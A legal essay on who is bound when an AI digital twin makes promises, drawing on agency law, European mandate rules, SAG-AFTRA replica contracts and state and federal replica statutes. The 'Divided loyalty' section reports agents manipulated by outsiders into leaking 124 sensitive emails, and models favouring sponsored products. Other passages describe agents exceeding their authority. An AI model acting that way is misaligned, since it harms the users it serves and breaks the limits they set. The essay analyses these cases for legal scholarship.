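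For these reasons, it is harsh to hold users to everything their software says. A defender of the tool view would correctly answer that the client knows even less about the twin than the consultant does. Agency law addresses this through apparent authority. If the consultant had told clients to settle terms with the twin, the consultant could not use a private limit on the twin's powers as a defense.

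### What an agent may infer

When instructions are incomplete, agency law gives the agent implied authority to act on what the agent believes the principal wants. The agent must actually hold that belief, and a reasonable person in the same situation, with the same knowledge, must be able to share it. The belief can rest on the situation in which the principal placed the agent as well as on instructions. A principal can't avoid being bound by a reasonable decision just because it turned out badly.

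Desai and Riedl give the example of a boss who, at 3 p.m., tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the Postal Service $75. The assistant likely had authority to choose FedEx, because the boss stressed speed and said nothing about price.

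They also cite *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio*, a 1999 federal case from Texas. The court held that authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport.

Specific instructions leave an agent less to infer. In a variation from *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), the principal allows up to $100 for delivery by 10 a.m. An agent who picks UPS at $95 over the Postal Service at $75 is probably still acting within their authority, given recent problems with the mail. An agent who spends $150 exceeds that authority and may have to pay the extra $50 personally. A principal who gives an agent wide discretion is bound by the agent's reasonable choices, even if the principal comes to regret granting it.

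Sometimes an agent's only reasonable option is to ask what the principal wants. Kolt notes that human agents can have a duty to seek clarification, and he likes the idea of training "humble" AI agents that remain uncertain about their user's goals and so check more often. Questions from a human agent take up time that delegation was supposed to save, but a twin can text its owner in a second. This is a good reason to read a twin's implied authority more narrowly than a human assistant's, at least when the owner is awake and the client can wait.

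### When inference is the whole job

A twin is meant to infer what its owner wants. If implied authority covers whatever an agent reasonably infers that its principal wants, a good enough twin might seem to have authority to act for its owner in every part of life.

It doesn't, because the test concerns what the principal wants *the agent* to do. The consultant may want the job but also want to accept it personally. People often keep a decision for themselves even when the answer is obvious. For example, someone who intends to accept a marriage proposal would be annoyed if their assistant said yes for them.

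It is also unclear which of a person's words give a twin authority. A twin may draw on a decade of emails, hardly any of which were instructions to it. Suppose the consultant once emailed a friend that they would take any work at any price. A twin might infer that $8,000 is acceptable, but an assistant who found the same email couldn't reasonably read it as permission to offer clients a discount.

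A setting that tells the twin to "deal with clients as I would" is different, because it is addressed to the twin and very broad. If the consultant had written that, and the files showed several recent jobs at $8,000, the twin might well have implied authority to accept this one.

The word "believe" remains awkward. Gervais and Nay argue that courts routinely infer, impute and even invent intent to allocate blame and manage risk, so legal intent was never simply a report on someone's inner state. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, describes a related proposal by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin to govern AI systems through objective standards that substitute for mental states.

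A court could treat belief the same way, by asking whether a sensible human assistant with the twin's instructions and files would have thought the consultant wanted the job accepted. Nobody would need to interpret the twin's weights. The comparison is a little strained, because no human assistant has ten years of someone's emails in mind during a call, but it is workable.

Owners can reduce the guesswork. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper whose lead author built an AI impersonator from their own messages, suggests adapting the Levels of Automation framework to limit a twin's authority. Engineers use such scales to describe how much a machine decides before a person steps in. The consultant could let the twin book meetings on its own but require approval before it quotes a price.

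### Limits that engineers can build

The human agent who overspent on delivery owes $50. A twin has no $50, and the threat of owing it won't make the twin more careful. This is why Desai and Riedl want engineers to prevent, by other means, the harms that agency law prevents among humans. Their 2025 paper names four:

- The *errant tool* exceeds what its user wanted, like a shopping bot that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs.
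- The *bad tool* helps a malicious user do harm faster and on a larger scale.
- The *agentic loyalty problem* arises when an agent serves the company that deploys it. A user wants an item for under $500, and the agent buys it for $450 although another seller offered it for $425, because the company has a deal with the first seller.
- The *disclosure problem* concerns counterparties, who need to know for whom the agent is acting so that they can decide whether to deal with that person.

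Computer scientists already work on the problem of the errant tool. They call this work *value alignment*, which means getting a system to act in line with human values when its stated goal is incomplete. AI companies mostly train for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but Riedl and Desai argue that these aren't enough without loyalty and disclosure. In the $450 purchase, for example, the agent did what the user asked and may have told no lies, but a human agent who did the same would have breached the duty of loyalty.

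The 2026 article adds that software can be easier to restrain than people. Much of the restraint comes from *APIs*, the defined channels through which one program requests data or actions from another. A clerk can sign a contract even if his boss has forbidden it, but a program connected to a calendar only through an API that offers meeting slots can't use that API to place an order. Engineers can also make software report to its user, with little room to deviate, or explain a planned action early enough for the user to stop it.

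Limiting access to other systems works better for a shopping agent than for a twin. A shopping agent needs access to a store and a payment card before it can do much damage, whereas the consultant's twin only had to say yes. Engineers would also have to restrict what the twin says on calls, and listing every sentence that might amount to a promise is much harder than limiting access.

### A mandate that the counterparty can prove

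A European version of the view places more of the burden on the counterparty. The civil codes of continental Europe treat the power to act for someone as a grant from that person, often called a mandate. Under the French Civil Code, a principal must honor what an agent agrees to within the power granted, but must honor anything beyond it only if the principal ratifies it. Under the German Civil Code, a contract made without authority remains pending until the supposed principal approves or refuses it.

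For twins, this would mean that the user is bound only under a mandate that the counterparty can prove, such as a signed statement that the twin may accept jobs worth up to $10,000. The codes were written for human agents, but they already contain useful rules. A German tenant who receives a notice to quit from the landlord's agent can promptly reject it if the agent doesn't produce a written power of attorney. In France, a counterparty who doubts an agent's power can write to the principal and set a reasonable deadline for an answer. Silence then counts as confirmation if the letter warned that it would. The client could do the same with the consultant, as long as the twin doesn't answer the letter.

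Both countries also protect some counterparties who reasonably relied on the appearance of authority, so a rule requiring proof of authority every time would be stricter than existing law. It would also be inconvenient, since few clients would want to inspect a certificate before agreeing on a deadline. The rule would be more attractive if software could check the certificates.

Jurcys, Kozuka and Fenwick (2026), in *A Private Law Framework for Personal AI Replicas*, also want to connect legal rules to technical design. They say replicas strain areas of law including contract and liability, and they find existing rules fragmented and underdeveloped for software that works as an extension of someone's identity. They propose a single approach rather than separate changes to each doctrine. It combines private law with two principles of data architecture. The first, *individual data dominion*,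 is that people control the data from which others could build their replicas. The second is that this data stays private by default.

The aim in contract and liability, as elsewhere, is to make consent, transparency and accountability work in practice. Tech Policy Press' *Digital twins demand a new social contract* presents these principles as a way to organize data around individuals instead of enterprises.

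In a dispute like the consultant's, the main benefit of controlling the twin's data and settings would probably be evidence of what the twin had permission to do on the day of the call. But control over data doesn't determine what that permission covered, so a court would still have to apply something like the implied-authority test.

### Divided loyalty

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, think the comparison with human agents fails. Agency law assumes that one principal instructs one agent, but several parties shape an AI agent. A company trains the model, a host runs it under its own policies, and a developer adds instructions and tools, all before the user types a request. The user can't see or change most of this.

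In their account, an agent's loyalty is therefore divided from the start. They cite a 2026 study of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Outsiders can also take control of an agent, because it processes all its input as text and can't reliably tell its user's words from a stranger's. In another study they cite, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. A client who wanted a discount might try something similar on the consultant's twin.

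Perfect loyalty to the user would also be unsafe, because a system that ignored its provider's safeguards whenever the user wanted would help the user commit crimes.

The critics' other main argument is that liability can't discipline software. Human agents behave well partly because they could lose money, their reputation or their freedom, and an AI agent has none of these. Better models may fix some of the failures that Cheong and colleagues describe, but liability still wouldn't deter them.

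This criticism is less damaging for contracts than it looks, because the client's claim depends on the agent's authority, not on the loyalty the agent owes the principal. A disloyal agent can still bind the principal, and a loyal one can exceed its authority. However, the agent's duties matter for implied authority, which lets an agent bind the principal by acting on a reasonable guess about what the principal wants. The principal can sue an agent who guesses carelessly or acts disloyally, and without that remedy implied authority is much worse for the principal.

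The client also loses recourse against the agent. A human agent who makes a deal without authority is generally answerable to the counterparty, but a twin can't be. Kolt quotes Simon Chesterman, another legal scholar, who concludes that agency law stops being useful just when AI becomes most autonomous, because the principal isn't liable for acts beyond the agent's authority and nobody else is answerable for them.

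### Putting the duties on the provider

The obvious reply is that somebody else is there. Liability can't deter a model, but it can deter the company that sells it.

The critics partly reach this position themselves. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of their paper, discusses a hypothetical literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI to pitch new authors' books to publishers. The software can't be LitAI's subagent, because a subagent must be personally liable and must put the author's interests above the agency's. The paper concludes that the only plausible option is to treat LitAI as the agent, with full responsibility for what its software does. It also warns that providers can use their terms of service to cap damages or force disputes into arbitration, which would leave the author with little more than a nominal right.

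LitAI is an easy case because it offers to represent people. The company behind the consultant's twin may only have sold a subscription. It never agreed to act for the consultant, so ordinary agency law wouldn't make it an agent, and the duties would have to come from a contract or a statute. Marks says an older proposal to impose fiduciary duties on digital platforms never took hold in law. Cheong and colleagues think such duties suited platforms poorly, partly because users rarely gave platforms tasks. Users do give tasks to AI agents, so the case for such duties is stronger now.

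They would spread the duties along the supply chain, much as American investment law divides them among advisers, brokers and custodians. They also suggest strict liability for defined kinds of harm, and presumptions against whichever party controls the evidence. Kolt would look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. When a twin acts outside its settings, that will often be the provider, because the consultant can choose the settings but can't ensure that the model follows them.

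Operators should still be liable in some cases, though. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that if liability for accidents depends on control, people will avoid liability by not controlling their software. The Restatement already makes principals liable for harm caused by carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. A comparable rule would apply to a consultant who ignored months of transcripts in which the twin made promises it shouldn't have. Such a rule wouldn't settle whether the client has a contract, but it would give the people behind the twin a reason to keep it within its limits.

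### What the consultant owes

On this view, the consultant doesn't owe the report. They allowed the twin to answer questions and book meetings, and neither task requires accepting work or setting a price. A sensible assistant would have offered the client a call with the consultant to discuss the work and its price.

The answer changes if the consultant had knowingly let the twin accept earlier jobs, had told the client to settle terms with it, or chooses to keep the deal after learning of it. Otherwise the client, who did nothing wrong, has to persuade the consultant to take the job or find someone else who can finish by the 30th. Under a strict mandate rule, even the twin's earlier jobs wouldn't help the client without proof that it had permission to accept this one.

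## The view that consent must be specific: performers' union contracts

Under agency law, a court can fill gaps in someone's instructions with what a sensible agent would have inferred. Actors have good reason to dislike this rule, because a studio with a convincing replica of an actor could save money by inferring that the actor would have agreed to a great deal on camera.

Their American union, SAG-AFTRA, has bargained for a stricter rule. A performer who has agreed to the making of a replica must also consent to each new use of it, knowing what that use will be. In its *FAQs on AI*, about its 2023 deal with the studios, the union told members that they would control when and how their replicas appear. It hadn't tried to ban the technology, partly because it has no control over companies that don't bargain with it.

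In these contracts the studio runs the replica, so it is the operator and the actor is only the represented person. Actors worry much more about the studio putting the replica in a scene, a sequel or an advertisement they would have refused than about the replica agreeing to write a report. The contracts therefore limit what the studio may make the replica do.

A studio owns a replica it made in connection with an actor's job. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, compares this to old footage, which a studio owns but can't reuse in a new film without asking the actor and paying again. Jurcys and colleagues want people to own their twins, but performers have obtained a good deal of control over their replicas without owning them.

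### What an actor agrees to

SAG-AFTRA and the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios, put replica terms into their main film and television contract in 2023, after a strike that lasted months. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) contains the text. It divides replicas by origin:

- An *employment-based digital replica* comes out of a job. The studio makes it in connection with the actor's work on a film, with the actor's physical participation, to show the actor in scenes that they didn't perform.
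- An *independently created digital replica* appears in a film on which the actor has no job. It must be recognizable as a real performer, and it must play a character. A replica that appears as the actor in person falls outside the definition.

Suppose a studio hires an actor for a film and wants to scan her. The studio has to tell her at least 48 hours before the scan, or when it hires her if that is later, and get her consent. The consent must be "clear and conspicuous", and she has to sign or initial it separately from the rest of her contract, so a bold paragraph in a contract that she signs once at the end doesn't count.

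Scanning a performer gives the studio a replica but no general right to use it. To create new footage with the replica, the studio needs her further consent, which must include a "reasonably specific description of the intended use" in the film. The union's other contracts and several state statutes have since adopted the phrase, which the 2023 contract doesn't define. Presumably "her character drowns in the engine room" would be specific enough, while "additional scenes as required" would be too vague.

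If the studio later wants to use a performer's replica in a different film, it has to describe the new use, get her consent and bargain over a separate fee. It generally can't get that consent when it first hires her, which is when she is least able to refuse. An exception covers a set of films identified in advance, such as a trilogy. The studio must then describe the use in each film, and the consent for a later film is valid only if she also works on it or has died before production starts.

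The studio must also pay the actor for the days she would have needed to perform the replica's scenes herself, unless her existing salary would have covered them. The studio must estimate the number of days in good faith and by objective criteria.

The text makes many exceptions to the consent requirement. A studio may alter footage without consent if the result remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". It may clean up sound, adjust costumes and match an actor's lip movements to a foreign language. It may also replace dialogue about a plane crash in the version it sells to airlines. A studio also doesn't need consent to use an independently created replica in satire, docudrama or other work that the First Amendment protects.

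An actor's consent survives her death unless she limited it when she gave it. An agent's actual authority, by contrast, ends when the agent learns that the principal has died. The difference makes sense if the actor's consent is a license. A studio halfway through a film needs to know that it can finish, and the replica's lines in the film aren't promises that the actor's estate would have to keep.

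An actor who thinks a studio has used their replica in ways they didn't consent to can take the claim to arbitration, but the arbitrator can award only money and cannot order the scene removed from the film.

### Repairs in the 2026 agreement

The current film and television agreement runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030 (Screen Daily, 2026). Members ratified it with 91.42 percent of the vote, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, though only 19.25 percent voted.

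The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) summarizes for agents the agreement's replica terms. Most of these terms fix obvious weaknesses in the 2023 text.

The 2023 definition of an employment-based replica required the actor's physical participation, which in practice meant a scan. Studios can now build a replica from footage shot for the film itself. A studio that did so could have argued that the actor never participated in making the replica, so the rules didn't apply. Under the new agreement, the rules apply whether or not the actor was scanned.

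The exemption for footage that stays "substantially as scripted" had a similar flaw, because the 2023 text didn't tie it to any particular script. A studio could have rewritten a scene after shooting it, altered the performance to match and claimed that the result was as scripted. Under the 2026 agreement, only a script the performer received on or before the last day they performed the scene counts.

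For films that start shooting on or after July 1, 2027, a studio will need the performer's permission to use a replica to dub a performance into another language. Dubbing was previously exempt from the consent requirement. When members asked why in 2023, the union answered that its contracts already permitted dubbing.

The 2023 text left the actor's fee for an independently created replica to bargaining. Studios now have to pay at least the rate for a day's acting, plus *residuals* (the payments actors receive when a film is shown again or sold to a new market) wherever a human performance would have earned them.

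The change for strikes is larger. Under the 2023 terms, an actor's replica could be used during a strike if she had consented beforehand, within the limits of what she had signed. The union admitted this in its 2024 bulletin but insisted that it wouldn't weaken a strike. The 2026 agreement forbids any use of a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could have refused to work. Edits that don't require consent can presumably continue.

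Two other terms deal with what happens to the replica afterwards. The first requires studios to limit access to people with a legitimate business need and to make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent copying. Under the second, a studio that sells a replica stays responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer commits in writing to the same rules, including arbitration. Without the second term, a studio could have sold its replicas to a company with no money, leaving actors with valid claims but no way to collect compensation.

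A studio also needs an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, although it doesn't have to volunteer what the reason is.

Studios could still avoid these requirements by inventing a performer who resembles nobody. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that there is "very little distinction" in capability between such a synthetic performer and a replica. But a replica requires the consent of the performer it copies, who also gets paid. So the agreement requires a studio to show that a synthetic performer would bring "significant additional value" even compared with a replica of a real performer.

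### Advance consent in commercials

Advertisers work faster than film studios and often want variations on a campaign, so the union's 2025 Commercials Contracts let a performer agree to more in advance. The contracts run through March 2028, according to the memorandum of agreement that SAG-AFTRA (2025) signed with the advertising industry.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes 48 hours' notice of a replica as a requirement, but according to SAG-AFTRA's summary of the terms (2025), a producer only has to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to get consent 48 hours ahead, or 24 if it hires the performer late. A performer who first hears about the replica on the day of the work can refuse in good faith. The producer may then end the job but must pay the performer for that day.

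A performer can consent to commercials that nobody has hired them for yet, but only if those commercials are for the same advertiser and product line and fit the description the performer agreed to. Someone who appears in a toothpaste commercial could agree in advance to more commercials for that toothpaste, but not to one for the same company's dog food. Production of the later commercials must also start while the original is still within its permitted period of use, normally 24 months.

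A producer pays at least 1.5 session fees for each commercial with a replica performance, unless the performer's earlier pay already covered it. The usual fees for showing the commercial are extra. The producer needs explicit consent before making a replica appear nude or do anything that could offend a reasonable person. Any strike suspends consent to new performances. When its right to keep the replica runs out, the producer has 90 days to delete every copy and certify in writing that it has done so.

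This is the closest the union comes to a standing permission. It resembles the permission Cristian Volpato gives brands through Callandor, but it covers a narrower subject and has an end date.

### Darth Vader without a script

A film studio or an advertising agency knows a replica's lines before anyone hears them. In May 2025, Epic Games added a Darth Vader to its video game *Fortnite* that spoke to players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Nobody knew his lines in advance because he responded to whatever players said. LeBlanc (2025), in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Complaint Against Epic Games*, reports that players soon had him swearing and using slurs.

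Jones, who died in 2024, had apparently given his consent. Carcasole's *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite* reports that he signed a deal with the voice-cloning company Respeecher for uses of this type. But it is hard to believe that he would have approved the slurs, and none of the film contract's limits would have ruled them out. The lines could not depart from the script because there was no script. A description such as "Darth Vader will converse with players" would have been accurate and reasonably specific, but would still have covered the slurs.

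On May 19, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge against Epic's subsidiary Llama Productions with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes between unions and employers. The union said it celebrates the right of members and their estates to control their replicas. But it objected that Llama had replaced human work without notice or bargaining, including the work of actors who used to imitate Vader's voice for games. The charge was not over what Vader said. Proskauer (2025) also describes the dispute as being about the process rather than the technology.

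The charge produced no known ruling. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) relays social media posts from July 31 saying that the union had withdrawn the charge, but neither side had announced a withdrawal. Epic continued with the technology, and in April 2026 it unveiled a feature that lets creators of *Fortnite* worlds add talking AI characters.

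### What the game contract does about live speech

When Vader arrived, the union had been on strike against the big game companies since July 2024, and replicas were the main issue left to settle. The union had already identified the problem with live speech in a March 2025 chart of both sides' proposals. SAG-AFTRA (2025) explained that games have long joined recorded words and phrases together. With *real-time generation*, a replica creates the words and phrases while someone plays. The union told members that it is therefore "impossible to know in advance what will be spoken in your voice".

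That admission is awkward for a view based on informed consent, since a performer can't be fully informed about lines that don't exist yet. The union tried to limit the permission in other ways. It proposed that consent to live speech expire after five years unless the performer renewed it, and that companies pay at least five times *scale*, the union's minimum rate, for each year of use. The companies offered five times scale with no expiry.

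The companies' offer of May 9, reproduced in SAG-AFTRA's *Last, Best, and Final A.I. Proposal* (2025), raised the minimum payment to 7.5 times scale for a game, still with no expiry. The union's proposal would have cost a company 25 times scale over five years. GamesBeat reports that the final Interactive Media Agreement has the 7.5 figure. According to TRT World, members approved the agreement in July 2025 by 95.04 to 4.96 percent, and the companies it covers include Llama Productions.

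Under the agreement, a company must disclose whether it will use a replica for live speech. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, which draws on the full text, adds that the company must report within 90 days of a game's release which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay. The company must also tell the performer beforehand whether the part involves profanity, sexual or violent content, or racial slurs. This disclosure is useful for scripted lines, but for a character like Vader, a company could honestly answer no because players, rather than the company, came up with the slurs.

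Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025) reports that consent lapses if the company's use no longer matches the description the performer agreed to. This protects performers when a company moves a voice to a different game, but much less when a user gets the replica to say something objectionable in the original game.

The rules on strikes have the same weakness. SAG-AFTRA's interim agreement, which game companies could sign during the strike, suspended a performer's consent throughout any strike. The May offer was narrower. A strike would automatically suspend consent for the games it covered, and performers could suspend consent for other games by written notice. But neither rule would apply to a live replica already built into a game, and Slator reports that the final agreement keeps this exception.

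A voice actor on strike can therefore stop a company from generating new lines for next year's game, but her replica in this year's game continues to generate unscripted lines. Agency law would treat her better, since a principal can usually revoke an agent's authority. Replicas that converse with people are the hardest for performers to stop, even though they are more like agents than any other replicas in these contracts.

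### The producers' case for broader consent

Much of what producers want is permission to keep editing. They have digitally altered voices and faces for decades, and the 2023 text acknowledges this and lets them continue in line with their "historical practices". Asking for an actor's consent to each minor edit, such as removing a hum from a soundtrack, would be impractical. Game companies made a similar point about movement, since games nearly always animate characters by combining recorded actions in response to the player's buttons. The union agreed and left such movement out of its demands.

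Producers also want consent that covers a whole series, so that they don't lose a major character partway through a franchise. In March 2025, both sides' drafts barred producers from getting consent for later games when they first hired a performer. The May offer added an exception for an identified franchise, and Slator's description of the final terms includes that exception. The offer's version is looser than the film contract's exception for trilogies, which requires the studio to describe the replica's use in each film. The offer required only a description of the replica's use in the franchise, with pay agreed separately for each game.

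Producers have another argument about live characters, but it has to be reconstructed because the offer doesn't give reasons. Players have paid for a game with a talking character. If every strike or lapsed consent silenced that character, the company would have to patch the game or disappoint its customers. The union's own five-year proposal made an allowance for old games that nobody could still patch.

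Producers can also point to performers who would rather not approve every use themselves. According to Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), a game company doesn't need separate consent for an independently created replica if the replica comes from a third party that the performer has authorized, such as a licensing platform. The performer has then delegated consent to that third party, and the questions about what an agent may infer apply to it as well.

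There is a good case for broad consent in editing and a reasonable one for a planned series. The case is weakest for live speech, because neither the company nor the performer knows what the replica will say. Broad consent then mostly shifts the risk to the performer, who can't adjust the software.

### The objection that the terms are too weak

Some performers and their supporters think the union settled for too little. World Socialist Web Site's *SAG-AFTRA releases full tentative agreement, amidst growing distrust, criticism* (2023) urged members to reject the 2023 deal as a betrayal and complained that voting had begun before they could see the full text. The site is a partisan opponent of the union's leadership, but more neutral readers also had doubts about the wording. Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA's New AI Regulations* found a lot of vague language in the union's summary and singled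 out "reasonably specific description", which appears five times in the summary's sections on replicas and alterations. A briefing from the Production Guild lists the same phrase among "deliberate / acknowledged grey areas" that people can interpret later.

Members asked the union whether the word "reasonably" gave producers a loophole. The union replied that there was enough legal precedent for an arbitrator to insist on a specific description, and that anyone who received a vague one should call for help. This is a prediction about how arbitrators would rule, and it may well be right. Game performers also worry that their contract covers only replicas whose output is "objectively identifiable" as a particular performer. Davis+Gilbert note that the agreement doesn't clearly define that phrase. The union had wanted to use business records to identify the performer, since many voice actors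 play monsters in voices their own families wouldn't recognize.

A more serious weakness is that a performer who refuses consent may lose the job. When asked whether a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't consent to a replica, the union answered, "The short answer is yes." It added that producers were already making scans a condition of employment, though less openly. An actor who needs the money will probably sign a specific description as readily as a vague one.

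Specific consent still helps that actor. It limits what she has sold, so the studio must return to her and pay for any other use, and by then the submarine film may have made her harder to replace. It does little for a performer whom no studio will need again.

### The consultant's consent

The consultant's permission was fairly well drafted by the performers' standard, because it specified that the twin could answer questions and book meetings. Accepting a job and agreeing to a price are separate uses, and each needed its own consent. The consultant did not consent to either, and so has not agreed to write the report.

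The agency view reached the same answer, but the two views would disagree about a broad setting such as "deal with clients as I would". Under agency law, that setting could give the twin implied authority. A performer's representative would say that it describes no particular use and permits nothing beyond what the consultant plainly had in mind. The consultant's silence about earlier jobs wouldn't help the client either, because the union's contracts require a signature.

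SAG-AFTRA's contracts govern dealings between performers and the companies that run their replicas. When a studio goes beyond what an actor agreed to, it owes the actor money, and the audience has lost nothing. A consultant who runs their own AI twin fills the roles of both performer and studio, and the person who stands to lose is the client, who never signed anything. A rule about what the consultant consented to therefore doesn't settle whether it was reasonable for the client to rely on the twin.

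The rule works better if someone else runs the twin. Suppose the consultant works for a consulting firm that has built a twin of her to talk to its clients. She has signed a description that covers only questions and meetings, but the firm lets the twin take on work, and the twin promises a client her report by the 30th. The performers' view protects her well. The firm used her replica for something she hadn't agreed to, so it should pay her for that use. She has made no personal promise to the client, and the client's claim, if there is one, is against the firm.

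Even then, her description would have to allow for a twin that generates its own sentences. She can't approve them in advance, just as Jones couldn't approve Vader's, and a client may push the twin to offer a discount, as players pushed Vader to use slurs. She would do better to list the acts the twin may not perform, such as quoting a price or accepting a job, and have the firm build those limits into the software.

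## Statutes on replica contracts and rights in likeness

SAG-AFTRA's terms bind only the companies that sign its contracts. An audiobook narrator with no union and a consultant whose firm has built an AI replica of her both have to rely on the general law of likeness. Since 2024, several legislatures have changed that law to address AI replicas.

### The right of publicity

Most American states let people sue a business that uses their name, face or voice commercially without permission. This *right of publicity* grew out of privacy law. The Supreme Court gave it an economic basis in 1977, in a case about a television station that had shown Hugo Zacchini's entire human cannonball act on the news. *AB 2602* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on replicas, quotes the Court's reasoning that the right resembles a patent or copyright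 and exists to stop others from taking for free what they would normally pay for.

California's statute covers the knowing use of someone's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising. New York requires written consent and has protected voices since 1995, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York*. Because people can refuse these uses, they can also sell permission for them, as actors and athletes do when they license their likenesses to studios and advertisers.

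Some of these licenses are very broad. The committee's analysis quotes a contract, taken from a 2023 New York Times article, in which a "Player" permits the use of their actual or simulated voice and likeness, for no extra pay, in all technologies "now known or hereafter developed, throughout the universe and in perpetuity". Someone who signed such a contract before voice cloning existed probably thought it covered products like posters and DVDs.

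### California's AB 2602

The bill became law as the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*. It applies to contracts in which an individual agrees to perform personal or professional services. A replica clause in such a contract is unenforceable if all of these conditions hold:

- The clause permits a replica with the individual's voice or likeness to do work that they would otherwise have done in person.
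- The clause lacks a reasonably specific description of the replica's intended uses.
- The individual had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose contract expressly addresses replicas.

A clause fails only if all three conditions hold, so it can survive if either its description is specific or the person who signed it had a lawyer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *State laws regulating AI in entertainment industry* (2025) gives the same reading. The committee's analysis states in one place that even specific clauses would fail without a lawyer or union, which doesn't match the draft it was analyzing.

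Each condition leaves some room for argument. A company might claim that a replica doesn't replace anyone's work if it does something nobody could have done in person. Jeremy Allaire's twin, for instance, talks to more employees than he could meet himself.

A clause is exempt from the description requirement if the uses fit both the contract and the "fundamental character" of the original recording. This exception presumably covers the kind of cleanup that film contracts also permit.

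The lawyer must have negotiated the replica rights for the individual, not just reviewed the contract. The commercial terms must also appear clearly and conspicuously in a document the individual signed or initialed.

### A vague clause and a precise one

Suppose a narrator signs the "throughout the universe" clause when she records an audiobook, and two years later the publisher uses a replica of her voice to read the sequel. The publisher can't enforce the clause for the new recording because the replica is doing work she would have done, the clause describes no particular use, and neither a union nor a lawyer represented her.

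The rest of her contract survives, including any promise to work exclusively for that publisher, so she might be able to keep her replica out of the sequel but still be unable to record a book for a rival publisher.

If her lawyer had negotiated the same clause and won her an extra $5,000 for it, the clause would be enforceable under section 927, even with its reference to the universe, as long as the commercial terms were clear.

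A precise clause might read: "The publisher may use a replica of the narrator's voice to read corrections of up to 200 words in the second edition of this book." The narrator could sign that clause without a lawyer and it would be enforceable, even if the publisher paid her only a dollar, because the statute sets no minimum price.

The statute also doesn't set a maximum scope. A clause that let the replica read every cookbook the publisher issues for the next thirty years would describe the use quite specifically. A court might object to the clause for another reason, but not for lacking a description.

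The statute covers performances fixed (roughly, recorded) on or after January 1, 2025, no matter when the parties signed the contract. The Chamber of Commerce had opposed an earlier draft because it applied retroactively to existing contracts. The committee doubted that people who signed generic clauses years ago had expected those clauses to make a performer obsolete, and it thought the bill would probably survive a constitutional challenge.

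The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, complained that the bill would override SAG-AFTRA's 2023 agreement with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers. The committee accepted many of the association's requests and borrowed wording from that agreement. An earlier draft required a clause to define and detail *all* the proposed uses. The agreement's phrase "reasonably specific description" replaced that requirement, and its meaning is uncertain in both the agreement and the statute.

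### New York, Tennessee and Washington

New York's counterpart, the New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025), has almost the same conditions and makes a failing clause void as contrary to public policy. (A stray "not" in the part about lawyers makes it hard to read literally, but New York presumably meant the same thing as California.)

Under California's definition, a replica must be highly realistic and readily identifiable as the individual, while under New York's, a layperson must be unable to readily distinguish it from the real voice or likeness. A twin with the consultant's face and a slightly robotic delivery might therefore count as a replica in California but not in New York.

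Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness Voice and Image Security), which took effect in July 2024, instead gives individuals a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. Blake notes that liability can extend beyond whoever publishes an unauthorized replica to the developers and distributors of the tools used to make it. A singer can therefore sue more companies, including some with the money to pay damages.

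But the Tennessee right is also freely assignable, meaning its holder can transfer the right itself rather than just license its use. A singer in Nashville could apparently sell the right in her own voice outright, and the buyer would then hold the ELVIS Act's broad protection.

Washington State added "forged digital likenesses" to its protections on June 10, 2026. The word "forged" suggests that the law addresses imitation without the person's permission rather than the terms on which they might give it.

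### The federal NO FAKES bill

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every individual, famous or not, a federal right to authorize replicas of their voice and visual likeness. People could license this right but could not assign it while alive, and creditors couldn't take it in a bankruptcy. The bill's main sponsors, Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn, drafted a substitute text under which a living adult's license must meet three requirements:

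- The individual must sign it, in writing.
- It must include a reasonably specific description of the replica's intended uses.
- It can last no more than 10 years.

A license is valid only "to the extent" that it stays within the time limit, so a 15-year license would presumably be valid for ten years. For anyone under 18, a license can last at most five years, ends no later than their eighteenth birthday, and needs a court's approval. None of these rules applies if a union contract that addresses replicas governs the license.

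These terms are stricter than California's because they don't allow a vague description even when a lawyer helped with the contract. The narrator's "throughout the universe" clause would fail with or without a lawyer.

The version introduced in the U.S. Senate in May allowed an authorized representative to sign a replica license for a living adult, but the substitute text requires the adult's own signature. Under the substitute, a manager couldn't sign for an actor, and a digital twin with access to its owner's electronic signature couldn't license itself.

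A company such as Callandor, which checks campaigns against Cristian Volpato's permissions, might still be able to approve those campaigns, because the bill also treats anyone licensed to authorize uses as a right holder. Volpato would have to sign that license himself, and it isn't clear how much he could then leave to Callandor.

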